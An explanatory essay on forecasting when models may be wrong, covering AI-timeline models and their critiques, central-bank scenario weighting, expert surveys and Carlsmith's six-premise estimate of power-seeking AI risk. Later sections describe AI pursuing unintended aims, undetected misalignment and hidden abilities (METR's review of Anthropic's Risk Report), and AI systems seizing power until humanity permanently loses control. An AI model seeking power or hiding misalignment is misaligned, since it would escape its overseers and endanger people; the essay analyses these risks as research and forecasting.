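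Suppose half the customers at a café order soup. One model forecasts 30% and another 65%, and the café starts by giving them equal weight. After a hundred customers, fifty of whom ordered soup, the 65% model has about 98% of the weight because its error is slightly smaller, and the averaged forecast is 64%. After two hundred customers, if half still order soup, the 65% model has more than 99.9% of the weight.

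Stacking chooses the weights whose mixture of models would have predicted past cases best, rather than weighting each model by how likely it is to be true. It scores each past case with a forecast made without using that case. Yuling Yao, Aki Vehtari and colleagues extended the technique in 2018 to forecasts that are whole probability distributions. In the café example, stacking gives three sevenths of the weight to the 30% model and four sevenths to the 65% model, so the mixture predicts 50%, which is correct.

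But if 80% of the customers wanted soup, no mixture of the two models could forecast more than 65%. Stacking also needs many past cases that resemble the one being forecast. A café can collect a hundred within a week, but someone forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has none and has to hope that success at predicting smaller steps carries over.

A forecaster can add a "something else" model to the list, as Wheatcroft and colleagues suggested for scenarios, and give it a prior probability. But the method also requires the probability of the data under "something else". Since "something else" makes no predictions, the forecaster has to make up that probability as well as the prior.

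Leonard Smith, a statistician who works on weather and climate models, has made the more modest proposal that forecasters publish their own estimate of the "probability of a big surprise" next to the model's probabilities. This is the chance that the model leaves out something so important that its probabilities are misleading. Forecasters don't have to say what the surprise would be.

An estimate of the probability of a big surprise can be useful even when nobody knows what the surprise would bring. Suppose a model gives a flood a 5% chance, and its makers put the probability of a big surprise at 20%. The flood's overall chance is then between 4% (0.8 × 5%), if surprises never bring floods, and 24% (4% + 20%), if they always do. A town deciding whether to build a wall may find this range frustrating, but it is better informed than if it had seen only the 5%. However, the 20% is itself a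 judgement, and no one can check it against a single flood.

### How the growth curve sets the date

Forecasts of AI progress have been a public test of all this. *AI 2027* came with a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended a trend in AI systems' time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

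The answer depends on the shape of the curve. In about 45% of the simulations, growth was "superexponential": the first doubling took about 4.5 months, and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out what this implies. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, added up the doublings:

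4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The doubling times never add up to more than 45 months, however many doublings are included, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then. An AI that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one that began with an hour. A Reddit user tried something like this with the whole model, starting it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date for a superhuman coder was then 2035, and the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

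titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data. Both were superexponential, both had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months for the same year. With only eleven data points, the past couldn't settle which was right. The model did sample many of its inputs from wide ranges, but this is parameter uncertainty, and titotal's complaint was mostly about the form of the curve. Even the 10% had no range around it in the original version.

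*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the model's makers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug that had moved the median by nine months. They fixed everything that titotal and another critic had raised and made a few small improvements of their own, which moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

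They thought that, if anything, 45% had been too little weight for superexponential growth. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that a quantity can only become infinite in finite time (or, in their model, with finite computing resources) if it grows faster than an exponential. They also argued that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project doesn't need to learn much more to manage a two-year one. On the nanosecond starting horizon, they said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

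The reply about the nanosecond is fair. The argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because it supports a curve that eventually bends upwards but not any particular starting point or sharpness for the bend. Lifland tried to estimate the sharpness from his own experience of programming, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. His judgements about tasks of hours and weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and those about tasks of weeks and years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, 7% gives an infinite horizon after 64 months and 30% after 15. He called his intuitions weak evidence, and the team remained "highly uncertain" about the curve's form.

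They defended publishing anyway because they thought "vibes" with a model were better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AI will arrive. titotal preferred plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and offered no rival forecast.

### Adding more methods

By August 2026 the team had accepted that time horizons were a weak basis for forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would correspond to their new milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They added two other ways to estimate when it would arrive.

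One method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Uplift minus one grows steadily, since an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model has more parts, including a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The other method extends the relation between an AI's general ability and the leading company's revenue, and relies on a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone.

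Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results. This is model averaging with weights set by judgement. It addresses part of titotal's complaint, because the forecast no longer depends entirely on the shape of the time-horizon curve. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

That agreement counts for something, but for less than it would if the three methods were independent. All three use the same model of how computing power and research will grow, and the same few people chose the inputs. AI Futures Project conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs, though Lifland looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift numbers.

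### Moving the answer by judgement

Lifland doesn't adopt the model's result even after the averaging. In April 2025 the two versions of the original model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. According to AI Futures Project, he put some weight on the possibility that the model was muddled, badly framed or missing something, and some on other approaches that mostly gave later dates.

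Doubt about a model can move a forecast's median by two years, as in this made-up example. A model gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2030. The forecaster expects much slower progress if the model is wrong, with a 10% chance by the end of 2028 and 20% by the end of 2030. With 60% of the weight on the model, the combined chance is 34% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030. The median moves from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030, although the forecaster still thinks the model is more likely right than wrong.

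Lifland said in August 2026 that 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's date of December 2028. The corrected time-horizon version had also moved to within about a year of his forecast. This is some evidence in favor of allowing for unknown mistakes, but it is one forecast by one person, and the date hasn't arrived.

Allowing for error in a model can move a forecast earlier as well as later. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the new model's. For a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, his median was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He thought the model was too slow between the two milestones because it left out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy, so his medians were three years closer together than the model's. Adding a couple of years to every date as a general precaution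 would have moved the later milestone further from his estimate.

In the August update, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland adjusted the same model's forecast quite differently. Kokotajlo moved the arrival of an automated coder one month earlier and became a little more confident. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These cuts are roughly what would follow from a one-in-eight chance that the model had failed completely and that no automated coder would arrive before 2035. Lifland lengthened his forecast again, but by less than in 2025, because the new model had been tested more.

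| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They differ by five months at the early end and by forty years at the late end. Their inputs also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of doubting the model. Still, a newspaper that reported only the medians would miss most of the disagreement.

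These forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier material had implied that the team was adjusting for such slowdowns, but the team admitted that it hadn't thought much about them. It now leaves them out on purpose, which is reasonable if readers notice, though the assumption is easy to overlook. To predict when an automated coder will actually exist, readers still have to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

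### A safety argument that can expire

The condition behind a forecast can also change after someone makes the forecast. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the dangers of its own models, including misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It based this on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

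METR reviewed the argument that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though METR didn't change its conclusions before publication.

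So METR and Anthropic gave much the same answer for different reasons, and the reasons matter for the next model. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if a model is too limited to do great harm and 1 in 50 if it isn't. If METR is 99% sure that the model is limited, the total chance is about 3 in 10,000. If METR is only 70% sure that a later model is limited, the total is about 6 in 1,000, or twenty times higher, even though the risk in each case hasn't changed.

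One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so an estimate that relies on limited capabilities needs a date and has to be redone for each new model.

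## Giving probabilities to a set of named scenarios

An average over several models gives the probability of each outcome but doesn't show what would cause it. A planner who wants both can list the central scenario with several others and give each a probability, leaving some probability for futures that fit none of them.

The port authority could do this by splitting up the 0.2 chance that the canal closes. Suppose it puts closure by war at 0.08, closure by drought at 0.07 and every other kind of closure at 0.05, and thinks cargo has a 5% chance of doubling if war closes the canal and a 20% chance if drought does. The open canal, war and drought scenarios then contribute 0.56 + 0.004 + 0.014, or 0.578, to the chance of doubling. The other closures add between 0 and 0.05, so the total chance is between about 58% and 63%. The width of that range shows the board how much the forecast depends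 on cases that nobody has described.

Those probabilities are made up, and the hard part is finding real ones. Central banks have tried several ways of doing it.

### Scenarios and distributions at the Federal Reserve

Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, economists at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington write a briefing now called the Tealbook. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these briefings have described risk. Since the mid-1990s, the briefings have set out the staff's central scenario, called the baseline, and a handful of alternatives. In December 2018, the baseline forecast was for the economy to grow by 2.4% over the following year. In one alternative, falling asset prices and trouble at financial firms caused a recession, and the economy shrank by 0.7%.

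The Tealbook gave no probability for that recession. Staff produced each alternative by changing the assumptions they fed into an economic model, and sometimes the model too. A model like this can calculate the effects of a fall in asset prices, but it doesn't estimate how likely the fall is.

In 2017 staff added a probability distribution for growth to the same chapter. They estimate it from the errors in past Tealbook forecasts under different economic and financial conditions. The distribution can show that low growth has become more likely, but not whether the cause would be a banking crisis or weak exports, because the calculation doesn't model either one. A committee member who wanted the probability of a financial recession couldn't get it from the scenarios or the distribution.

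Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote scenarios for their own briefing (the Blackbook), gave each one a weight by judgement, and combined them into a single distribution. In December 2007, the month the Great Recession began, the Blackbook put a 25% chance on the economy shrinking during 2008. The average probability given by outside economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was 7%.

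Adrian and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what the New York staff knew. Their bank deals with Wall Street firms every day and supervises the largest banking groups, so they saw strain in the lending markets before it appeared in the economic statistics. Weighting scenarios let them put that knowledge into a forecast. But an outsider could not have reproduced the weights, and one good forecast is weak evidence that the weights were usually right.

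### Bernanke's case against fan charts

From 1996 the Bank of England relied on distributions, published as fan charts in which coloured bands spread out from the central forecast to show the range of likely inflation. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended giving the charts less prominence. He found them hard to interpret and thought they did little to convey the reasoning behind the Bank's view of the risks. He preferred scenarios, which, unlike fan charts, can describe what might go wrong and how the Bank would respond, such as what would happen to interest rates if energy prices jumped.

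The Bank began publishing scenarios regularly in November 2025. In April 2026, during an energy shock from the Middle East, it dropped its baseline and published three scenarios. The European Central Bank had kept a baseline in June 2020, but its staff first wrote mild, severe and very severe pandemic scenarios and then chose which one to call the baseline.

Bernanke's complaint is mostly about communication. Readers can at least see from a fan chart that very high inflation is unlikely, but if they are given three scenarios without probabilities, they have to guess how likely each one is and may well treat them as equally likely. Some forecasters leave the probabilities out on purpose, but a committee that has to choose an interest rate will probably want some idea of them.

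### Turning scenarios into one distribution

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate a weight for each scenario. The user first picks a reference distribution, which is the forecast of the full range of outcomes they trust most. It could come from a statistical model or a survey. A computer then searches for the weights that bring the mixture of scenarios closest to that distribution.

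Most of the Federal Reserve's scenarios give a single figure for growth, so each of these has to be turned into a distribution before it can go into a mixture. The 2025 paper does this by entropic tilting, which makes the baseline distribution agree with the scenario while changing it as little as possible, as judged by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the scenario supplies only a median, tilting multiplies the baseline's probability curve by one constant below that median and by another above it, so that half of the probability falls on each side.

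The "credit crunch" scenario of December 2007 had the economy shrinking by 0.4%, while the baseline had it growing by 1.3%. A bell curve fitted to the baseline's published range gives about a 7% chance of growth below −0.4%. Tilting therefore raises the curve about sevenfold below −0.4% and roughly halves it above. The result has two humps, one for the crunch and one left over from the baseline. Adrian and colleagues take odd shapes like this as a sign that the scenario lies where the baseline gives little support. In 2026 they used a simpler method for the 2007 scenarios, shifting the whole baseline curve so that its centre matched each scenario's figure.

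The next step is to mix the distributions:

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + αⱼpⱼ(y)

Here y is growth, p₀ is the baseline distribution, the other p's are the scenario distributions, and the α's are weights that add up to one. The formula has the same form as Bayesian model averaging, but the weights depend on the reference rather than past data.

The 2025 version also includes a "backstop", a deliberately wide distribution that doesn't represent any particular scenario. Its median is the median of the scenarios' medians, and its 15th and 85th percentiles are the lowest 15th and highest 85th percentiles among the scenarios. For December 2007, the median was 1.4%, and the two percentiles were −1.0% and 2.9%. The backstop serves as a kind of remainder, so a large weight on it is a warning that the list of scenarios is incomplete. But its width comes from the scenarios, so if the staff imagined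 only mild trouble, the backstop will be fairly mild too.

### How the computer compares two distributions

The measure of closeness is the expected misclassification rate. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between the mixture f and the reference p, draws a growth figure from whichever the coin picked, and shows it to a statistician. If the figure is y, the statistician should give a probability of f(y)/(f(y) + p(y)) that it came from the mixture. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability that the statistician gives to the wrong distribution:

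π = ∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

If the two distributions are identical, the statistician can only give 50–50 odds, and the rate is 0.5, its highest value. The rate falls as the distributions become easier to tell apart.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, recession and growth. Recession has a 20% chance under the reference and a 10% chance under the mixture.

π = (0.2 × 0.1)/0.3 + (0.8 × 0.9)/1.7 ≈ 0.490

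The mixture leaves out half the risk of a recession, yet it scores only 0.01 below a perfect match. If it left out recession entirely, it would still score 0.444. Because the score changes so little near a perfect match, Adrian and colleagues also report the effective sample size, which is 100% for a perfect match and would be about 94% and 80% in these two cases.

The computer chooses the weights that give the highest rate, subject to two restrictions. A small penalty keeps every weight above zero, because otherwise a tiny change in the inputs could move all the weight from one scenario to a nearly identical one. No alternative may have more weight than the baseline, because the baseline is the central forecast.

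### The weights for 2007 and 2018

For December 2007, the 2026 paper matched the same scenarios first to the New York staff's distribution and then to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The 2025 paper used a statistical model from the New York Fed and included the backstop.

| Scenario for 2008 | Growth | Weight, New York staff | Weight, outside forecasters | Weight, statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
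| Baseline | 1.3% | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.238 | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.04 |
| More room to grow, or better exports | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Interest rates as markets expected | 1.6% | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
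| Backstop | 1.4% | none | none | 0.27 |

Two scenarios share a row because they had the same growth forecast. A method that uses only growth cannot distinguish them, so each paper kept only one of them.

The credit crunch gets a weight of 0.238 with one reference and 0.013 with another, about eighteen times less. The housing correction gets almost no weight in any column because its growth forecast was so close to the baseline's that it did little to help match the risk of a deep recession. Its low weight therefore doesn't mean that housing was safe.

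The weights are tied because the rule does not allow any alternative to outweigh the baseline. This rule worsened the match with the outside forecasters. The scenario with 1.9% growth scored 0.469 on its own, but the best permitted mixture scored only 0.452. The outside forecasters were more optimistic than the Board's staff, and the rule kept the weights from fully reflecting that.

The effective sample size was 69% with the New York staff as the reference, so the scenarios left a large part of their distribution uncovered. Adrian and colleagues attribute this to the two bad scenarios, which were mild and came from a staff model that left out the bank runs and forced sales that worsen a crisis. They would prefer to write a harsher scenario, perhaps with a different model, and recalculate the weights. The statistical model gave a similar figure of 71%, but its method was developed after 2007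 and nobody could have used it then, so the 2026 paper switched to forecasts made at the time.

By December 2018 the economy was calmer, and the scenarios matched the references better.

| Scenario for 2019 | Growth | Weight, New York model | Weight, Board model | Weight, New York model with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% | 0.476 | 0.871 | 0.376 |
| Financial recession | −0.7% | 0.069 | 0.003 | 0.060 |
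| Stronger supply side | 3.1% | 0.153 | 0.086 | 0.152 |
| Greater interest rate sensitivity | 1.5% | 0.133 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Foreign slowdown | 1.6% | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.376 |
| Supply constraints | 2.4% | none | none | 0.006 |

The effective sample size was 96% for the New York model and 89% for the Board's. Yet the weight on a financial recession was more than twenty times higher with the New York model, because that model gives extreme outcomes more probability. When the 2025 paper matched the New York model using a list that included a backstop, the baseline got a weight of 0.64 and the backstop only 0.08.

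The weights in the last column match growth and inflation together. The weight on a foreign slowdown rises from 0.169 to 0.376, although the outlook for foreign economies is the same in both calculations. The slowdown scenario combined weak growth with low inflation, which helped to match a reference with lower expected inflation than the baseline.

### When a weight is a probability

For this reason Adrian and colleagues warn against reading the weights as the chances that the scenarios will happen. A high weight means that a scenario helps to match the reference better than the others on the list. They give one condition under which the weights are true probabilities. The baseline, the scenarios and the reference must all come from the same model M, and the scenarios' assumptions A₀, A₁ and so on must exclude each other and cover every possibility. The mixture is then the rule of total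 probability from the port example:

p(y|M) = p(y|A₀,M)P(A₀|M) + p(y|A₁,M)P(A₁|M) + …

Neither Tealbook meets the condition. In 2007 staff built every scenario with one model, but the references came from elsewhere, and the list of scenarios clearly didn't cover every possibility. The distinction between a weight and a probability is easy to forget. For example, a sample summary in the 2026 paper puts almost half the weight "on the Baseline materializing", which most readers would take as a probability.

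The method also depends on the reference being right. If the reference gives a crisis too little probability, so will the weights, however good the crisis scenario is. When policymakers disagree about the reference, Adrian and colleagues suggest publishing the weights under each candidate and treating the spread as a range. For the credit crunch, the two forecasts made at the time gave a range from 1% to 24%. A range that wide shows the disagreement, but a committee would still have to decide which forecast to believe.

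### Asking experts for the weights

Forecasters who have no reference distribution can ask experts how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. One question described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every human programmer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them.

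The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than the probability of each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote probably thinks Biden's chance of winning is much higher than 55%.

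titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows with several worked cases that the size of the error depends on how well experts expect the panel to judge. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't.

expected share = 0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 34%

This expert should answer 34%. An expert who answered 23% and had the same view of the panel would believe that rapid progress had only a 5% chance. The share and the probability are certain to be equal only if every panel member will recognise the right scenario.

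The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The survey scores answers by squared error, so experts should give the average share they expect. If it used absolute error, the first expert should give the median share, 20%. titotal doubted that many people worked this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about probability. The published 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

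The institute asked about the panel's votes so that it could reward accurate forecasters. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what the group will conclude. titotal accepted that some questions must be scoreable, and suggested also asking for the probability directly. Asking both seems the best solution, since the direct answer shows what experts believe and the answer about votes can be scored later.

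By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's results, which draw on many other questions, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

Bouchard also objected that the list has no option for futures outside the three scenarios. If AI progress had stopped in 2025, the best match would still be "slow". One of the report's authors replied that panellists could understand this, and that the question wasn't meant to measure extreme possibilities. In that case, "slow" covers every future closer to the slow scenario than to the other two, so readers can learn little from its share about whether the described scenario will happen.

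Bouchard also thought the slow scenario would push people's answers upwards because it required so much progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Later events have weakened this objection, at least for software. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that both experts and superforecasters had expected too little progress.

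The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's June 2026 update, gave no new shares for the three scenarios. It repeated a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

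The update also asked about AGI, with clearer wording. Panellists were still forecasting a vote, but they answered with the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Because that date is conditional, a person who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same person's forecasts for other dates suggest that the chance would reach 50% only around 2057.

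### Checking that the numbers fit together

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the three scenarios again, this time asking for probabilities. Each was still the probability that an expert panel would judge that scenario the best match. Economists gave slow progress 38.6% on average, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the general public gave it 18.1%. Participants also forecast US economic growth both overall and for each scenario, so it is possible to check whether their answers are consistent.

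Means can be checked exactly, because the scenario means, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, must add up to the overall mean. Suppose someone who assigns the same probabilities as the economists expects average growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one.

overall mean = 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.5%

If this person gives any other overall mean, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

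The survey collected medians, which don't have to add up in this way. Suppose growth is exactly 2% in one scenario, which has a 60% chance, and exactly 6% in another, which has a 40% chance. The weighted average of the two medians is 3.6%, but the overall median is 2%, because growth is 2% in more than half of all futures. The overall median only has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians, so someone who forecasts a median of at least 3% in every scenario and 2.5% overall has made a mistake. Karger and colleagues looked for inconsistent forecasts and invited the forecasters to revise them.

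The economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% in the rapid-progress scenario. The overall figure can be this close to 2025's growth of 2.4% even if the economists took the rapid scenario into account. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, an extra percentage point of growth in that scenario raises the overall mean by only 0.14 points.

Probabilities of passing a threshold must also add up across scenarios, so they can be used to check the extremes. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% after rapid progress. Since rapid progress had a 14% chance, the overall chance of such growth must be at least 1.4%. A forecaster who gave these probabilities but put the overall chance at zero would be inconsistent, even if their medians looked sensible.

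The economists' range within the rapid scenario was wide, and also included a 10% chance of growth below 1%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even if the experts had agreed on the probability of every scenario, most of their disagreement about the economy would have remained.

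## Multiplying the probabilities of the premises

A forecaster can write the central scenario as an argument in which each key assumption is a numbered premise. The forecaster estimates how likely the first premise is, then how likely the second is if the first is true, and so on, and multiplies these probabilities. For the port authority, the result is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. This is the chance that both premises hold, which is lower than the chance that cargo doubles.

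The rule behind this works for any number of premises, whether or not they affect each other:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The best reason to multiply the probabilities of the premises is that people easily overlook how much a conclusion requires. Someone who hopes to move abroad in spring may need a buyer for the flat, a mortgage for the buyer, a visa and a job. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of getting all four is only 41%, although every step looks fairly safe. Written premises also help people find out why they disagree. If two people put a risk at 5% and 0.5%, they can compare their probabilities for each premise.

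### Six premises about AI

Probably the best-known argument of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070, AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it could achieve by gaining power over people. The table lists his probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, next to the numbers from Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of a dozen people who reviewed the report.

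| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
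| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | 5% | 0.5% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, although they give the same probabilities for three of the six premises. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to take longer, which accounts for a factor of 2.6, and thought people would find it easier to correct the problem, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from his view that AI systems which took over might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. This last disagreement is largely about ethics, so evidence about computers would not settle it.

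Carlsmith didn't put much trust in the exact figure. Low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises.

He invited readers to put in their own numbers. A reader who now thinks the first two premises are practically certain, and leaves the other four unchanged, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Some people think the second premise is already true, since companies are spending heavily on AI agents. Others reply that it refers to the time when APS systems become feasible, and that some other kind of AI might look more profitable by then. Carlsmith never said how much money would count as a strong incentive, so it is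 hard to tell who is right.

### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy later gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them also experts on AI, answered Carlsmith's questions individually in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the superforecasters could challenge each other and other people could join in. The superforecasters made their final revisions in May 2023. The last two columns show the median answer at each stage.

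| Premise | Carlsmith | Working alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
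| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

After discussion, the superforecasters gave about twice Carlsmith's probability that the first three premises would all hold, but only about a fiftieth of his probability for the last three taken together. They thought people would probably face strong temptations to build dangerous systems, but would then almost certainly stop those systems before they took over.

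The bottom two rows don't match, but not necessarily because anyone made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives them 100% and 20%, the second 20% and 100%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But two of the three forecasters put the chance of both premises being true at 20%, so the median overall answer is 20%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians can give too high an answer, which seems to have happened in 2022.

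A few individual answers are harder to explain. One superforecaster gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall probability of 15%. Another gave six that multiply to 0.007%, but an overall probability of 5%. Perhaps they were counting catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, although the question was about all six being true. Most of the others gave an overall probability close to the product of their six.

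The study also asked about AGI directly. The median superforecaster gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. Assuming it would, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 a loss of control over it would make humanity extinct or drastically limit its future.

0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024

That is 2.4%, compared with 1% for the six premises. The difference in dates could explain the whole gap. If AGI arrives in 2065, it has five years to cause a catastrophe under the six premises and 135 under the second question. If all of the 1% falls in worlds that have AGI by 2070, the risk in those worlds is 2.5% by that date. A further 3.5 percentage points over the next 130 years would bring it to 6%, so someone could easily believe both estimates.

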